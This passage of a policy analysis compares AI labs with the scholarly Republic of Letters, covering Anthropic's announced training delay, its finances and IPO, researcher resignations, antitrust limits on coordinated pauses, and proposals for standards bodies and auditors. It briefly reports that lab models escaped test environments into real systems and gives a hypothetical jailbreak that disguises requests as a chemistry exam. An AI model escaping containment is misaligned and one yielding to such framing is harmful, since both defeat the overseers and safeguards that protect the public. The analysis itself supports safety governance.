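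Anthropic published its account 17 days before it filed to go public, when bad news could have been especially expensive. But if it had hidden the incidents, investors who bought shares and later found out might have sued. Someone else might also have revealed the incidents first, because they involved government websites. Anthropic deserves some credit for the report and for restricting its own tests, but it may have had good commercial reasons to publish. The episode is therefore weak evidence that labs report embarrassing incidents because their rivals expect it.

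### The September call for a slowdown

Labs had supported slowing down in principle before September 2026. The Future of Life Institute noted earlier that year that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a slowdown or pause, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support one. But all of them wanted other companies and countries to stop at the same time, on terms everyone could verify. None offered to go first or defined what would start or end a pause.

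The only commitment in Amodei's 12 September essay that did not depend on rivals was to admit outside evaluators. He said they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trained its models and the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on limits, and asked those countries' governments to seek wider agreement with authoritarian states.

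*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" to Dario Amodei's essay, and that Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing development. OpenAI had delayed the launch of its Astra model the week before to strengthen its safeguards. That delay was costly, but it cannot have been a response to the essay. Neither Musk nor Altman committed to a particular limit on development, so it would be hard to tell later whether either had kept to one.

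By the end of November, Anthropic had done more than it had promised to do on its own. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had started work. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. It wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

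Anthropic also adopted an experimental waiting period. After it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The aim is to slow how quickly AI systems help build their successors. The wait is short, but the rule is unusually specific, and embedded evaluators could check it by comparing the date training ended with the date researchers first used the model.

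The training delay is the best evidence so far that a lab will accept a competitive loss for safety. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. The loss may be smaller than that, because Anthropic could use the time for other work and would have wanted to protect valuable model weights anyway. Its shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, so its investors had just bought into a company that advertises its caution.

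Anthropic also expects to benefit from a good reputation with researchers. Amodei writes that when new employees say they joined because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If so, safety can help a lab compete for staff, which gives rivals a reason to copy its practices even when nobody criticizes them for failing to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise whatever they think will get them hired, which would give rivals a false impression of what researchers value. He also thinks Anthropic's record is mixed, since it sometimes accepts a short-term disadvantage to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

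### Why new models are not proof of bad faith

The labs that supported a slowdown continued to release models. On 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, METR published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. In November, OpenAI announced two models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Anthropic announced two in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

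These launches are consistent with Amodei's proposal, which was to slow development, not stop it. Labs had probably done much of the work on the September models before he published his essay. Holding back a finished model might have protected users, but it would not have undone the research behind it.

Outsiders also learn little from a launch date unless they know what the lab had planned. Suppose Alder intended to release a model on 1 October but spent six more weeks testing it. Customers would see only the 12 November launch and might conclude that Alder had ignored the call for a slowdown. If Birch missed its own launch date because of a software fault and described the delay as caution, it would look more responsible than Alder, although only Alder had given up sales for safety.

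The number of launches can be misleading too, because a lab could release many small improvements while progressing slowly, or release nothing while using a much stronger model internally to speed up its research. The second case would worry Amodei more. To judge whether a lab was slowing down, evaluators would need to know when it had planned to start training and release its models, and how quickly its internal systems were improving. They would also need a limit to compare that progress with, but the labs that endorsed the slowdown have not agreed on one.

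## How does an AI company differ from a member of the Republic of Letters?

A scholar in the Republic of Letters who broke his word had to face his correspondents himself. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training, but no particular person had broken their word, and the company's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter. The researchers who work for AI labs are more like the scholars Goldgar describes than the labs are, so the table compares scholars, labs and researchers.

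| | Scholar in the Republic | AI lab | Researcher at a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the member is | A person | A company with investors, customers and contracts | A person with an employer |
| What a good name buys | Books, introductions, posts, patrons | Recruits, official goodwill, perhaps customers | Job offers, collaborators, an audience |
| Who judges it | Other scholars | Rivals, customers, investors and officials | Colleagues at several labs |
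| What exclusion costs | Letters, books and sometimes a career | Shared warnings, but not sales | Collaborators and perhaps the next job |
| How visible conduct is | Books are public and letters circulate | Launches are public; training and internal use are not | Colleagues see it; outsiders seldom do |
| How long members expect to deal with one another | A working life | Until one lab gains a decisive lead | A career, unless AI takes over the work |
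| Who bears the harm of a breach | Usually another scholar | Mostly people outside the industry | The same outsiders |

### What slowing down costs Anthropic

Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge for the rise in value of its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares).

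The company has also committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. Of this, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments.

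At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year. Its commitments for the next twelve months would use up all of that, and its total commitments of $895.4 billion equal about thirteen years of revenue at that rate. The company can therefore pay its bills only if revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep supplying money.

Delaying a model does not increase these payments, but it delays the income that should cover them. Revenue grew by about 47 per cent over the thirteen weeks to the end of September. If a six-week delay moved that growth path back by six weeks, quarterly revenue would be lower by 1 − 1.47^(−6/13), or about 16 per cent, which is roughly $2.8 billion on revenue of $17 billion. This estimate is probably too high, because customers would keep buying the existing models and growth also depends on how much computing power the company can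 get.

Anthropic can afford such a loss. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. In November, investors paid about $93.5 billion more for its shares, based on the 1.127 billion shares at $83 each that Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed. Permanently slower growth would be much harder for it to handle, because it has signed contracts that only a far larger company could pay for. Fixed spending is therefore a bigger obstacle to slowing development in general than to delaying one model.

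As part of the delay it announced on 30 November, Anthropic moved over 100 employees to safety work, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). The delay pushed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Any lost sales would come months later, when the finished model reached customers.

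### What investors can demand

Anthropic's investors have less formal power than most. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board, and a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. Ordinary shareholders therefore cannot replace the directors for being too cautious.

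Investors can still sell their shares. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's public benefit status might lead some investors to value its shares less. Any discount was small enough that Anthropic priced the shares above its expected range. This valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). But anyone who paid that price was counting on years of growth. If the company slows down and its shares fall, it will have more trouble raising money and attracting staff who expect part of their pay in shares.

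Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the company's central plan is to have its models help build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Investors who believe that have good reason to worry when Anthropic postpones a training run.

Anthropic also faced competitive pressure before the IPO. A week after Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was considering releasing a new model before going public to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to three people quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The objection is fair, but the IPO also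 raised money that makes a delay easier to survive.

Scholars also faced commercial pressure from printers, patrons and the book market, but they had not promised anyone thirteen years of their income. An AI company with commitments on that scale has less freedom to delay a release than a scholar had to hold back a manuscript for another year.

### Can a reputation for safety pay?

If customers, insurers and recruits rewarded safety, a lab could follow a norm and profit from it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon partly tests whether customers do. After the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using them. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals panel upheld that label in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute might lead customers to delay purchases or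 demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue nevertheless grew by about 144 per cent in the second quarter, after the dispute had begun. A company can evidently refuse its own government and still prosper. It is much less clear that customers rewarded the refusal, because they may just have liked the models. When growth slowed in the third quarter, Mowshowitz attributed the slowdown largely to how well Anthropic's models worked compared with its rivals'. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, which suggests buyers were comparing prices.

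Insurers gave nuclear power companies a reason to care about their inspection grades, but they can do less for AI. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe involving AI. This also limits how much premiums can discourage such a catastrophe, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether an accident does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion. Insurers could still charge less to labs that seldom have ordinary accidents.

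The evidence on recruits is better. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks people's careers, reported in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind the ratio was nearly eleven to one. Anthropic's reputation for safety may explain part of this, and it fits Amodei's account of what new employees say. But Anthropic was also smaller, with fewer engineers to lose, and its shares were rising fast. People who join for the safety work can also leave over it, and the company's reputation for safety then makes their departure more damaging.

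### Researchers as the closer parallel

A researcher's reputation follows them from one employer to the next, and they need the good opinion of people at other companies to find collaborators and jobs. Researchers at rival labs also write papers together, as they did on readable reasoning. Karpf calls AI safety "a very small world". News of bad behaviour travels quickly in a small world, which makes the field a promising place for norms.

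Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old pre-training researcher, announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, the last four months at Anthropic, and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He argued that researchers can see the hazards but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). He also called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

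Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day and kept his job. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Alex Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. On 14 September Bilal Chughtai, another former Google DeepMind researcher, echoed Coxon and warned that "we might be running out of time", according to The Straits Times.

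In less than a week, people who had worked at three rival labs had publicly taken the same side. But they all believed that AI might soon kill everyone, and researchers who consider this far-fetched had no reason to join them. They therefore look more like a group within the industry united by a shared doctrine than an industry-wide community united by shared norms of conduct.

Coxon objected to the race itself, not to a particular breach. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". A company cannot regain such a critic's respect by keeping its promises more carefully.

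Resignation can still work as a penalty, but its effect depends on who leaves. Losing a pre-training researcher probably slows a lab's next model a little, while losing a safety researcher may make the lab less safe. Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, resigned earlier in 2026 and wrote that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Safety Head Abandons Tech for Poetry, Warns of Global Crises* reported. If everyone with such scruples resigned, fewer people would remain inside the labs to object.

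Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. Coxon may have influenced the timing, but both men were also reacting to the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped from test environments into real computer systems.

### How far employees can bind their employers

Employees can force a lab to reverse a decision if nearly all of them act at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. But they were defending their chief executive, and a planned sale of their shares depended on the outcome. No comparable number of employees has threatened to leave over a skipped safety test.

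Employees of AI companies have a financial reason not to push for delays. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, according to Karpf, and employees who own shares lose money when a delay lowers the price. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he criticised just as harshly. Most of his colleagues stayed, including those who agreed with him.

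Confidentiality restricts what AI company employees can tell outsiders. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, under terms that put shares they had already earned at risk. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies not to enforce such agreements, to provide an anonymous channel for concerns, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. Someone who thinks AI is fairly safe could accept all these requests, so the letter comes closer to proposing a conduct norm than Coxon's posts do. All four current OpenAI employees who signed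 it did so anonymously.

Hubinger's post suggests that Anthropic, at least, tolerates frank opinions about the danger. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Coxon saying that many executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down for the press. A conduct norm needs more specific information, such as which test a lab skipped, on which model and when. Employees learn such things long before any rival could, and by telling others they could shorten the time a lab benefits from cheating. But confidentiality agreements normally cover this kind of information.

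Anthropic has given its employees a formal vote through a special class of shares that counts only on certain matters. This vote may not help them restrain the company's leaders. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the vote could also remove a check on the founders.

### Who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes?

Mathematicians expect anyone who builds on a colleague's unpublished idea to say so. In September 2026, that norm came under strain among colleagues with ties to rival labs. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In 88 hours, about 10,000 of the company's AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force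 acts on the fluid.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about this unpublished work, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). OpenAI denies having seen the work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says his prompts could not have influenced its model.

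A computer has checked the proof, so the dispute is only about credit. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Someone at OpenAI could have heard that a certain approach was promising without seeing any of the mathematics, and such a hint can save a lot of time. Mathematicians might disagree about whether it has to be acknowledged.

OpenAI answered the accusation by denying that it had seen the work, not by claiming that a company may use whatever it hears about a competitor's research. The norm evidently has some influence on a commercial lab, much as scholars who insulted each other in print felt obliged to make excuses. Enforcing it is harder because OpenAI holds most of the evidence that could settle the matter, including its internal messages and the instructions it gave its agents. In a quarrel over a stolen idea in 1700, both parties would usually have had letters to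 show.

Mathematicians can impose only mild penalties on OpenAI. They could avoid discussing unfinished work with its staff or stop using its tools, but they are a tiny share of its customers. Buckmaster and Alpöge continued their research and on 20 November released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that the equations can break down without any outside force. Other mathematicians may respond to the dispute by keeping their early ideas to themselves, which would hurt the whole field regardless of who was right.

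### Harm to people outside the community

Most of the differences in the table are differences of degree. Scholars also needed money, hid their sources and competed for fame. Kircher kept his patrons after his peers had stopped respecting him, much as a lab can keep its customers after losing the respect of other labs. The leaders and staff of a company can feel ashamed, even though the company itself cannot. The prospect of a decisive lead could become a difference in kind, because a lab that expects never to need its rivals again has little to fear from them. For now, the leading American labs are close enough to each other to expect further dealings.

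AI companies differ from members of the Republic of Letters in whom their misconduct harms. When a scholar stole a manuscript, the victim was usually another scholar, who could withhold favours and tell friends, and those friends knew they could be next. If criminals use a carelessly guarded model to shut down a hospital, the patients cannot retaliate by refusing to test the lab's next model or by no longer warning it about flaws. Rival labs can, but they have lost nothing and may even have gained customers.

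Anthropic's prospectus reflects this difference in standing. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else. Companies warn investors at length partly because investors can sue over what a prospectus leaves out. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh the interests of people the company's conduct affects, but under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so the hospital's patients could not.

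The worst case is partly an exception, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill the labs' owners and staff too. But this gives a lab a selfish reason for restraint only if its leaders believe such a disaster is likely, and conduct norms were supposed to work despite disagreements over doctrine like this one. It also gives labs no selfish reason to prevent smaller disasters, which would harm almost entirely strangers.

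Outsiders can make themselves heard through politics. The day after Coxon's posts spread, Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with them and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

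## When does cooperation on safety become collusion?

Competition law protects customers from agreements that suit the companies making them. Around 1700, the editors of scholarly journals promised to avoid subjects that another journal already covered, and considered this good manners. If rival AI companies made a similar promise today, American prosecutors could treat it as a crime, because dividing up a market leaves customers with less choice.

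### What the law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any business deal, so courts prohibit only unreasonable restraints. They condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output *per se*, meaning without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Good intentions are no defense for a *per se* violation. Felstead points out that two labs that set a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research could still be guilty of price fixing.

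Safety arguments also do badly under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once had a code of ethics that barred members from competing on price. It argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because the law does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. Labs that cited safety to defend an agreement to slow down would be making much the same argument.

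The Department of Justice, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the states and private plaintiffs can all enforce the antitrust rules, and private plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses. A lab could therefore be sued over its cooperation with rivals even if the current administration has no objection to it.

European Union law forbids similar agreements but has a written exception for companies that prove their restriction improves products or technology, gives customers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. In principle, this could excuse an agreement that an American court would condemn outright. The exception did not help Volkswagen and BMW, which the European Commission fined €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Law360's *EU Antitrust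 Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* also reports that the EU's antitrust chief said competition reduces the risks of AI, so labs cannot assume that EU regulators will be more lenient than American ones.

### Sharing a way around safeguards

Suppose Alder discovers that disguising a request as a chemistry exam bypasses any leading model's safeguards. It tells Birch, and both labs fix the problem. Neither sells less or charges more, and their customers get safer products. Felstead thinks most cooperation like this would probably survive a legal challenge.

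The risk grows if Alder says more than it needs to. If it adds that repairs will delay its next model until November, Birch learns that it can postpone its own launch or a planned price cut. Exchanging launch dates and prices can weaken competition even if rivals never make a formal agreement.

Lawyers' caution can slow even harmless exchanges. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), the law is too unclear for companies' lawyers to let researchers simply contact their counterparts at other labs. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect rivals copying their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. But the labs that report this fear are also asking for legal protection, and the article was written by people who helped develop a bill that would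 provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without any exemption, so competition law is not the only obstacle.

### Adopting a common test

Alder and Birch might next agree to run the same simulated network attack on every new model, with the same computing budget, and publish the results. Customers could then compare the models. Courts usually judge joint standards under the rule of reason, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this treatment to standards organisations and certain research ventures. Organisations and ventures that notify the government can also limit damages to the plaintiff's actual losses.

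A common test can still harm competition. If Alder and Birch agreed that neither would test beyond the common minimum, they would be doing what the German carmakers did. They could also design the test to keep a rival out. In 1980, to keep plastic electrical conduit out of a widely used fire-safety code, American makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to allow plastic failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later refused to shield the steel makers from an antitrust claim.

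Whether cooperation becomes collusion also depends on what happens when a model fails the test. If each lab decides for itself whether to launch, the labs have agreed only to measure and publish, but if both promise not to sell a model that fails, they have agreed to restrict output under certain conditions. That promise would protect the public more than the test alone, but it is much harder to defend in court.

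### Agreeing to wait

Felstead examines a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for a coordinated pause. Under the proposal, when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous abilities, the others also stop work on similar models until they have adequate safeguards. The proposal has four versions.

| Version | How the pause comes about | Legal risk, on Felstead's analysis |
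|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | The labs promise one another to pause | Considerable; a court could condemn it outright |
| Common auditor | Each lab promises the same auditor to pause when told to | Still serious, though independent, objective tests would help the labs' defence |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulator orders the pause | No antitrust violation |

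The simplest conduct norm is closest to the voluntary version. Labs that slow down because they expect disapproval, and see their rivals doing the same, have not necessarily agreed to anything. Courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as a conspiracy. But rivals can rely on one another more easily when they have promised something specific. Precise dates and tests would help Alder recognise a breach by Birch, but they would also give a plaintiff evidence of an agreement between them.

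On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, a plaintiff filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, using their public statements about slowing down to allege a pact to slow development. *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues that AI-safety coordination could become an antitrust*, a commentary written by ChatGPT and published by Hetzscholdt (2026), discusses the case. Public endorsements of a slower pace are weak evidence of a pact. The plaintiff might also point to private talks about a standards body, which began before the essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. But discussing standards is different from agreeing to slow down, and customers would struggle to show that they had already lost anything.

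Courts have good reason to be suspicious of joint delays. Suppose the labs Alder and Birch each plan to spend $1 billion on a model that will mostly take customers from the other. If only Alder cancels its model, it loses customers to Birch. If both cancel, each keeps its customers and saves $1 billion, while the public is left with older models. A delay that would hurt a lab acting alone can therefore be profitable when all the labs agree to it. Labs that have been cutting prices to compete might also welcome a pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

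The more a safety norm requires rival labs to act together, the greater the legal risk of agreeing to it under competition law. Customers lose nothing when labs tell each other about a flaw, and they may gain from a common test, but an agreed delay deprives them of a product they would have bought.

The law also restricts how labs can punish a member who breaks a norm. Alder is generally free to stop helping Birch on its own, but if several labs agree to cut Birch off, a court may treat this as an illegal boycott. In the 1930s, American dress designers agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and set up a tribunal to hear the shops' appeals. The designers said they were only protecting themselves from theft, but the Supreme Court upheld an order against them in 1941. Labs could enforce norms with less legal risk if someone published a record of breaches and each lab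 decided separately how to respond.

### Exemptions and official guidance

Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law on research ventures, which does not cover agreements to limit the supply of a product. A narrow exception could allow temporary pauses that respond to a newly discovered danger and are open to review. Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets rivals exchange information about cyber threats without violating antitrust law.

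Officials could act without Congress. In December 2024 the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, and Felstead suggests issuing new ones that cover AI safety. The old guidelines presumed many joint projects lawful if the partners together had no more than a fifth of the market. For research, they required at least three other independent efforts that could closely substitute for the joint one. Neither test would likely help the leading labs. Labs can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would sue. The department may decline to answer, which could leave the labs more exposed than before they asked, and even a favourable reply does not rule out a later lawsuit.

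According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), the agencies were revising the guidelines in July 2026. Just Security reported that a month later they still had not issued guidance on AI security. Even if they issue it, guidance cannot stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

The most ambitious proposal is the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which Senators Schiff and Banks (2026), a Democrat and a Republican, put forward in July. It would exempt both information sharing and coordinated delays. The dangers covered include AI that helps make weapons of mass destruction, escapes human oversight or improves itself in ways that create such risks.

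Under this bill, Alder and Birch could agree to delay their models after sending the Department of Justice a written notice of the danger and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval. If someone sued, the labs would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any other purpose was insubstantial, so a lab that also hoped to avoid a price war could lose its protection. The department could still ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the covered risks overall. But the notices would be secret, so smaller competitors could not check what the leading labs had agreed.

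Congress has moved slowly. AIP's page for the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action after the bill's introduction. Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

The labs have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration dismissed the request with that phrase. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption. The two requests are less contradictory than Ferguson implies, because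 a lab that fears being the only careful one could want either a law that binds everyone or permission to make agreements with its rivals.

Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications", as the steel companies did. The Chamber lobbies for business, so its panel is not evidence of a consensus among lawyers. Still, guidance looks adequate for sharing information about flaws and running common tests, which are probably lawful already. It would help much less with an agreement to delay, where the main problem is the law itself.

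### Who decides which labs are responsible?

In a community held together by norms of conduct, the members decide who is behaving well, and they may mistake their own interests for good conduct. For example, the Diamond Dealers Club expelled Martin Rapaport after he published a price list that the dealers' customers probably welcomed.

Cohere's Aidan Gomez accuses the leading American AI labs of something similar. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he compares their plans to the American system for rating bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission recognised three rating agencies but published no criteria for others to join them, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies collected fees from the companies whose bonds they rated, and they gave top ratings to the mortgage investments behind the 2008 financial crisis. An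 AI standards body could develop the same faults if its largest members paid for it and decided who could join. The Straits Times reported that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and first proposed the body, expects most of its money to come from industry.

Even a standard set in good faith can favour large companies, because much of the cost of testing does not depend on a lab's size. Suppose a full set of tests costs $5 million per model. A lab that releases four models a year and has annual revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on testing. A start-up that releases one model a year and has annual revenue of $50 million would spend 10 per cent.

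Open-weight developers let anyone download their models, so they cannot monitor how people use the downloaded copies or withdraw them after finding a flaw. A rule requiring either would effectively ban their products. The safety concern is real, since users can easily remove a downloaded model's refusals, but the rule would also eliminate a competitor to labs that sell closed models. Smaller developers and start-ups do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they have no vote on its shared practices.

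The leading labs can reply that the most serious dangers come from the most capable models, which they build and understand best. They would also have to follow any standard they wrote. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted federal oversight before they planned their own body, which is not what one would expect from companies trying only to keep rule-making to themselves. Gomez has commercial interests too. Cohere's safety framework sets no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a common standard might require more new work from it than from the leading labs.

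Labs could answer much of this criticism by basing the rules on what a model can do. Every developer could run a cheap screening test, and only those whose models showed dangerous abilities would need to run the full set of tests. A start-up with an ordinary model would then pay little, while one with a model that could attack a power grid would face the same tests as OpenAI. Some small companies would still have to pay for full testing, because their models could do as much harm as a large lab's.

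Open membership would give smaller developers a voice, though the steel companies showed that a wealthy faction can fill a meeting with its own supporters. Limiting each company's votes and giving seats to customers and independent experts would make this harder. If the standards were public, a lab that failed could challenge the result, and outsiders could see whether a requirement had a safety purpose. The body would still have to keep some test questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass, and questions about biological weapons could help an attacker. Small labs would therefore need an independent tester they trusted not to favour the companies that provided most of its funding.

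## What would auditors, a standards body or law add to shared norms?

An independent tester could also tell a lab's rivals whether it had run the tests it promised, which they can rarely find out for themselves. When a lab can profit from breaking a norm in private, norms alone don't ensure that anyone will see what it did, judge whether that broke the norm, or make the lab lose more than it gained.

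None of these is much use without the others. In the earlier example of two labs, a lab earns 10 per period if it keeps a testing norm and 25 if it secretly breaks it. Suppose inspectors find a cheating lab guilty with probability *q*, wrongly find an honest lab guilty with probability *e*, and fine a guilty lab *F*. An honest lab then expects 10 − eF and a cheating lab expects 25 − qF, so honesty pays at least as well when

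(q − e)F ≥ 15.

If the inspectors catch half of all cheats and never condemn an honest lab, a fine of 30 is enough. If they still catch half but also condemn a fifth of honest labs, the fine has to be 50. If they condemn no honest labs but catch only a tenth of cheats, it has to be 150. If they condemn honest labs as often as cheats, so that *q* equals *e*, no fine will work.

The table compares six arrangements, two of which are still only plans.

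| Arrangement | Who observes | Who judges | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The lab's staff and an auditor it hires | A committee of the lab's board | Nothing specified |
| SAFA, as planned | Outside testers, and labs reporting their own incidents | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the lab | Nobody; they can only report | Bad publicity |
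| California's SB 53 | The lab itself, and whistleblowers | A court, if the attorney general sues | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The European Commission, which can demand documents and test models | The Commission, subject to the courts | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
| Amodei's proposed law | Embedded evaluators and official or licensed testers | The government | A blocked release or training run |

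### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI.) Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia.

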